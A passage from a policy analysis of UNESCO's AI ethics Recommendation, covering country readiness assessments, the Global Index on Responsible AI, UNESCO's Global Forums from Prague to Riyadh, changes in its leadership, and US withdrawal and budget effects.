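Neither Namibia nor Cambodia had a finished AI strategy. Namibia was preparing one and had no law on buying AI systems, according to NBC Namibia, the national broadcaster. Namibia's assessment led to recommendations for AI regulation, data protection laws and new national institutions. The OECD database's summary of the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) describes overlapping institutional roles and low research spending, but also draft laws on data protection and cybersecurity.

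In all three countries, as in Chile, the government had begun writing policy before UNESCO published its findings. This is a sensible time for an assessment, but it makes the assessment's effect hard to isolate. Governments that accept an assessment tend to be planning to act already. AI strategies are also spreading anyway, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), they are growing fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. If Lao PDR adopts a strategy next year, UNESCO will probably take some credit, but many countries have adopted one without its help.

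A measure that nobody had planned before UNESCO suggested it would be better evidence of UNESCO's influence. The Chilean report has some good candidates, such as AI strategies for municipalities and a working group on AI and culture, which UNESCO called "highly innovative". But when UNESCO celebrated Chile's progress in 2024, its headline was about the national policy and the bill.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

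The Global Index on Responsible AI is a useful outside check on the country reports, because governments reporting to UNESCO on their own records have an interest in a favorable result. For the index, the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, hired a local researcher in each of 135 countries to look for public evidence of AI policies and their implementation.

The index follows the Recommendation closely. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) matches all ten principles and nine of the 11 policy areas to at least one indicator. The exceptions are health and international cooperation. Some of the matches are loose. The only indicator for the governance policy area, for example, is public access to information, which comes from an existing data set.

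The average score in the 2026 edition was about 35 out of 100, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's press release *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Where a country had an active policy on a subject, researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. Of 215 recent policies and laws, 164 were non-binding. Only 18% of countries required public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use.

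The researchers also deduct points when a government uses AI for purposes such as social scoring or biometric surveillance, which the readiness assessment doesn't cover. They found credible evidence of government misuse in 35 countries. UNESCO could ask about such uses in its own questionnaire, but some governments would then be less willing to take part.

Chile came 14th with a score of 61.91, second in Latin America after Brazil. Both countries were in UNESCO's first group of four assessments, so this looks like good news for UNESCO. Of the other two, Morocco was among the six African countries that scored above the global average, but Senegal was not.

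Some of Chile's points may come from the AI bill that its government now wants to replace, because the researchers counted draft laws under active discussion. They collected their evidence between November 2023 and September 2025.

The ranking also suggests that binding law matters more than UNESCO's advice. Eleven of the top 15 countries belong to the EU, and the researchers treated the EU's AI Act as equivalent to national law. European countries have other advantages, such as strong courts and data protection agencies, so the Act can't fully explain their high rankings. But it is hard to find a comparable group that did well because of a readiness assessment.

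Between the two editions of the index, the average number of responsible AI topics that Global South countries covered in their policies rose from 2.5 to 4.7. In these countries, 78% of the policies are non-binding. One would expect roughly these results if UNESCO were persuading governments to write strategies, but also if governments were copying their neighbours. A fairer test would compare assessed countries with similar unassessed ones, using the indicators that stayed the same. Overall scores are not comparable because the researchers changed the method between editions.

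### UNDP's parallel assessments

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) also assesses countries, through AI Landscape Assessments carried out in response to government demand. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 of them, completed between 2024 and 2026, with ten more under way. Like UNESCO, UNDP does not rank countries, and it warns that the 26 are not a representative sample.

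In its main argument, UNDP also criticises the idea of readiness, because AI often enters a government through procurement, suppliers' platforms and individual programmes before anyone has assessed whether the country is prepared. By then, officials need to know which systems they already depend on, where risks are appearing, and what they must be able to do to steer those systems.

When Chile launched its revised AI policy in 2024, more than 100 public services were already using AI, according to Marca Chile, and the science minister said that 35% of large companies were adopting it. An assessment focused on laws and national statistics could miss much of how those services were using AI. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment is better suited to examining such uses, but few public bodies have tried it.

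UNESCO and UNDP both assess countries' AI policies and could easily duplicate each other's work. A small country that accepted both assessments might have the same few officials answer similar questions twice and then receive two sets of recommendations. But the agencies can cooperate. UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) takes UNESCO's Recommendation as its starting point, so a government can apply UNESCO's standard without a separate report from each agency.

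## The Global Forums, UNESCO's leadership and United States membership

UNESCO promotes the Recommendation most visibly at its Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which it has held four times since 2022. The Czech Republic, Slovenia, Thailand and Saudi Arabia hosted the forums, and the European Union has helped to pay for them since 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). UNESCO announced something new at each forum, but companies promised to change how they build and buy AI only at the one in Slovenia.

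### Prague 2022 and Kranj 2024

The main products of the Prague forum were the readiness and impact assessments. They may be the most useful tools UNESCO has launched at any of the four forums, though it could have published them without holding one.

The second forum met near Kranj on 5 and 6 February 2024, according to UNESCO's *Promoting the Ethical Principles of the Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On the first day, eight organisations signed an agreement with UNESCO: Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Microsoft, Salesforce, Telefónica, INNIT and the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators. Arab News' *8 global tech firms commit to ethical AI in collaboration with UNESCO* (2024) reports that they agreed to guarantee human rights when they design, develop, buy, sell or use AI, and to act on any adverse effects.

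It makes sense for the promise to cover buying, because a company like Mastercard can do harm with software that someone else built. But the promise is hard for outsiders to check, because companies rarely publish which products they have changed or which purchases they have turned down. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the eight.

At Kranj, UNESCO also launched the Observatory, a website with country profiles drawn from the readiness assessments and a section called the AI Ethics and Governance Lab, which collects research, toolkits and examples of good practice. The site saves officials from searching for each country report separately.

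The weakness of this design is that a profile starts to become outdated as soon as the assessment ends. Chile's report, for example, predates the country's new data protection law. A profile stays accurate only if someone updates it after each such change, but regular updates need staff, and donors usually prefer to pay for new assessments.

### Bangkok 2025

Thailand hosted the third forum from 24 to 27 June 2025. Sources disagree about how many people came:

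- More than 1,000 participants and 35 ministers, according to The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025), a South China Morning Post report from a trip that UNESCO sponsored.
- More than 1,200 participants from 88 countries, according to ASPBAE, an Asia-Pacific adult education association that took part.
- More than 2,700 participants from 90 countries, according to IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026). IRCAI is an AI research centre in Slovenia that works under UNESCO's auspices.

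Pattaya Mail's *Thailand hosts 3rd UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2025) gives the number of countries as over 104. The largest attendance figure might include people who watched online or came only to side events, but none of these sources explains its count.

The Star reported that the US and Chinese governments sent no delegations to the forum and that OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek did not attend. The ministers came mainly from the Asia-Pacific region, Africa and Latin America. The forum was therefore useful for governments that mostly buy AI, but much less useful for influencing the companies that build the most capable systems. Irakli Khodeli, who headed UNESCO's AI ethics unit, called the event "a workshop for members to exchange notes", which is a fair description of what it could achieve without the absent governments and companies.

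Two speakers described obstacles to implementation. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, said that countries could easily agree on a term such as transparency but found it much harder to put it into practice. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, said that many civil society groups had lost funding when the United States closed its development agency.

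UNESCO launched two networks in Bangkok. One, for civil society groups and academics, is meant to help citizens take part in decisions about AI. The other, the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities, is for regulators. ASPBAE notes that UNESCO developed it with national regulators, including the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure.

The regulators' network is the more promising of the two because its members may have powers that UNESCO lacks, such as demanding documents or fining a company. A small country's regulator could also learn from a larger one how to inspect a system that both countries use. Luxembourg's data protection regulator reports that members used a closed session in Bangkok to discuss their priorities and the benefits of joining (CNPD, 2025).

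Nine months later, UNESCO was still explaining the network to possible members. SUFE's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026) describes an information session that UNESCO supported for Gabon's authorities on 31 March 2026. This pace is normal for an international network, but many countries, including Chile, have no dedicated AI regulator that could join.

The Bangkok forum also had a research workshop, and UNESCO published 36 abstracts from it in January 2026. According to BRIDGES's *Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures*, the partners behind a set of side events promised to look for ways to help UNESCO refine the readiness assessment. UNESCO has no obligation to use what they send.

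### Riyadh 2026

The fourth forum ran from 14 to 17 September 2026, alongside a Saudi AI summit. Before it began, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Riyadh Hosts UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* reported that participants would represent 194 countries. UNESCO has 194 member states, so this was probably the number of countries invited. About 60 ministers and international representatives attended.

The main product was a joint statement after a closed ministerial meeting on 15 September. allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026) calls it a declaration "adopted" at the end of the session. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) says it was issued by Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE, a Saudi centre for AI research and ethics.

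The statement commits only the organisers. If 60 governments had signed it, critics could quote it back to each of them. Because the meeting was closed, outsiders can't tell whether any minister objected.

The three parties stressed the importance of continuing to rely on the Recommendation. They also called for:

- more UNESCO support for countries writing national AI strategies
- particular attention to developing countries, especially in Africa
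- narrower gaps in access to AI skills and infrastructure
- closer cooperation between governments, companies, universities and civil society

The passages of the statement that news agencies reported contain no deadlines, sums of money or new duties, and most of the calls repeat what governments had already accepted in 2021. The statement does little to solve the problem that UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, raised at the opening, when she said that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI (Xinhua, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*, 2026).

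### Saudi Arabia as host

Civil society groups had already objected to Riyadh as a venue for the Internet Governance Forum, which the United Nations held there in 2024. In ARTICLE 19's *Saudi Arabia must not host 2024 Internet Governance Forum*, a network of groups told the UN Secretary-General that activists could not take part "freely and safely". In Access Now's *Internet Governance Forum must reverse decision*, signatories to a similar appeal asked for human rights checks before the UN chose any future host. Campaigners quoted by Computer Weekly said it was hypocritical for a country that imprisons people for social media posts to host a meeting on human rights.

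No comparable joint statement about UNESCO's forum seems to have appeared, but the groups may not have changed their minds. They may have been short of money, unaware of the event, or convinced by what happened in 2024 that protesting would not work.

Their argument applies at least as well to a forum on AI ethics. Paragraph 26 of the Recommendation opposes mass surveillance, and a Saudi researcher who wanted to discuss surveillance in their own country would have good reason to keep quiet in Riyadh.

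Neither UNESCO nor the host addressed this in their public remarks about the forum. In Al Riyadh Daily's *UNESCO Director-General Values Partnership with Saudi Arabia*, Director-General Khaled El-Enany welcomed the kingdom's efforts on ethical AI and said no country could govern AI alone. The Saudi culture minister said hosting the forum reflected the kingdom's "advanced position on the international stage", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Global Standing, Culture Minister Says*.

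UNESCO could reasonably argue that a standard for every country can't be discussed only in democracies, and that Saudi Arabia is investing too heavily in AI to ignore. These are good reasons to invite Saudi ministers but weaker reasons to let their government host the forum, because the host gains prestige and controls who can enter the country.

### Gabriela Ramos and the change of leadership

Gabriela Ramos, a Mexican economist and former OECD chief of staff, was the official most closely associated with the Recommendation. In 2020 she became UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, in charge of the sector that managed the drafting by experts, the negotiation between governments and, later, the two assessment tools. Her job was to keep the process moving until every member state could accept the text, and then to give governments a way to use it.

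Ramos argued publicly that industry self-regulation was not enough and that governments had to set and enforce rules. The argument is sound, since a company that delays a product for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. But UNESCO's own Kranj agreement is a form of self-regulation, and the Recommendation leaves enforcement to governments that may not want to enforce it.

In 2025 Mexico nominated Ramos to succeed Audrey Azoulay as Director-General. Ramos withdrew before the October vote and has since left UNESCO. The remaining candidates were El-Enany, an Egyptologist and former Egyptian minister of tourism and antiquities, and Firmin Édouard Matoko of the Republic of the Congo. UNESCO's Executive Board of 58 member states chose El-Enany by 55 votes to two. The General Conference confirmed the choice in November, and he took office that month.

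Several people now share the public role that Ramos had. Regnér, a former Swedish government minister, represented UNESCO in Riyadh and co-chaired the ministerial meeting. In Bangkok, Khodeli spoke for the AI ethics unit. Dafna Feinholz, a bioethics specialist, was acting director of the division for research, ethics and inclusion in May 2025, according to the programme for UNESCO's *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025).

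El-Enany has made AI a priority. In an Agence France-Presse interview published by Noovo Info as *L’UNESCO peut être un «modérateur» dans le «débat global» sur l’IA* (2026), he said that AI and science had accounted for most of his speeches, trips and conferences in his first ten months. He wants UNESCO to be a "moderator" in the global debate, and warned that AI could get out of control if nobody intervened. He also said UNESCO was working with more than 80 governments to prepare them for AI, and that its leaders were talking directly to the largest AI companies.

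Ramos acted as an advocate by taking a side on whether companies should regulate themselves, whereas a moderator needs both sides to keep attending. El-Enany still says that AI must be governed ethically, so the difference may be mostly one of tone. It would become a real change if UNESCO avoided criticising companies or host governments so that they would keep taking part.

El-Enany's most prominent partner so far is Pope Leo XIV, who spoke at UNESCO's headquarters on 25 September 2026, the first pope to do so since 1980. The pope said that new technologies must serve people and not become another "instrument of domination and injustice", according to EUalive's *At UNESCO in Paris, Pope Leo deplores the crisis of the United Nations*. El-Enany called the visit a political message in defence of multilateralism. Three days before it, President Donald Trump had accused UNESCO at the UN General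 Assembly of promoting mass migration.

### United States departures and returns

The United States has left UNESCO twice and is about to leave a third time.

| Date | Event | Main reasons the US gave |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1984 | Leaves | Politicisation, hostility to a free press, and poor control of spending |
| 1 October 2003 | Returns | UNESCO had reformed |
| From 31 October 2011 | Stops paying dues | UNESCO had admitted Palestine, and US law bars funding for UN agencies that do so |
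| 31 December 2018 | Leaves, after giving notice in October 2017 | Unpaid dues, the need for reform, and bias against Israel |
| July 2023 | Returns | Its absence helped China, including on AI standards |
| 22 July 2025 | Announces its third withdrawal | "Divisive" social and cultural causes, a "globalist" agenda, and the admission of Palestine |
| 31 December 2026 | Third withdrawal takes effect | |

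The gap between announcement and exit is long because, under UNESCO's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the calendar year after the notice. A departing state still owes any unpaid dues. One other state, Nicaragua, leaves on the same day. It objected to UNESCO's award of a press freedom prize to the newspaper La Prensa.

Azoulay, still Director-General in July 2025, said she deeply regretted the US decision but had expected and prepared for it. She said the US had given the same reasons as seven years earlier, although tensions within UNESCO had eased since then. She also said that those accusing UNESCO of bias ignored its work on Holocaust education and against antisemitism. Her reply didn't address Washington's objection to Palestinian membership. Member states had decided on that membership, so UNESCO's staff couldn't reverse it.

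UNESCO is also only one of many international organisations the United States is leaving. EUalive reports that in January 2026 Trump told US agencies to leave 66 of them. UNESCO therefore probably could not have kept the United States as a member by changing its AI work.

### The United States and the Recommendation

The United States had been outside UNESCO for almost three years when the General Conference adopted the Recommendation in November 2021, so it had no vote on the text. Its absence was a serious gap because many of the leading AI companies are American, though it may also have made agreement easier.

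AI then became one of the Biden administration's arguments for rejoining UNESCO. In 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken told Congress that UNESCO was working on rules and norms for AI, and that the United States wanted to be there. John Bass, another senior State Department official, said the country needed to be present if it was serious about competing with China in the digital age. The argument was more about who would write the rules than about the merits of the text UNESCO had already adopted.

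When the United States rejoined UNESCO, it had nothing to sign and only the usual duty to report. There was little visible US engagement with the Recommendation afterward, and the country sent nobody to the Bangkok forum, although it was still a member at the time.

The Trump administration opposes international AI rules in general. In its AI Action Plan, published the day after it announced the withdrawal, it complained that international bodies were promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. That September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The Recommendation gives UNESCO no such control, but the administration's objection to vague codes of conduct probably applies to it too.

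The State Department did not mention AI when it explained the United States' decision to leave UNESCO. A future president could therefore bring the country back, as has happened twice before, without first settling any dispute about the Recommendation.

### The budget and the AI work

The United States is responsible for 22% of UNESCO's regular budget, which consists of member states' compulsory dues. Azoulay's figure of about 8% is the US share of all UNESCO's money, including voluntary contributions. Together, the two figures imply that dues provide a little over a third of the total.

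The loss is therefore serious but survivable. UNESCO received no US dues from 2011 until the United States rejoined in 2023, and in that period it produced the Recommendation and both assessment tools.

Money was nevertheless a central dispute when the Executive Board met in October 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025), the United Kingdom, Argentina and the Africa Group were among those that supported "zero nominal growth", a budget that stays the same in dollars. If prices rose by 3% a year, such a budget would buy about 6% less after two years. Türkiye, Botswana and Saint Lucia complained that the Secretariat had not produced the spending plan the Board had asked for.

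UNESCO's AI ethics work is probably safer than most of its programmes. Outside donors pay for much of the assessment work, and the US withdrawal does not affect their grants. At the Board meeting, Albania named AI ethics as an area where UNESCO has real authority, and the United Kingdom listed responsible emerging technologies among its priorities. El-Enany's interest in AI should also help.

Gender and the environment, two of the Recommendation's 11 policy areas, are more exposed to political opposition than the others. Argentina said it would dissociate itself from any paragraph that mentioned gender or climate change. Its objection alone doesn't change the text, but if other countries joined it, UNESCO would find it harder to spend scarce money on those subjects.

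Donor funding also has a drawback. Saint Lucia pointed out at the same meeting that earmarked money creates imbalances, because the donor decides what it is for. A donor may readily pay for six new country reports, which come with public launch events. It is harder to find one to pay for updating the Observatory, reading governments' reports or returning to a country three years later to see what changed. UNESCO would normally fund this work from its regular budget, which will lose the American contribution.
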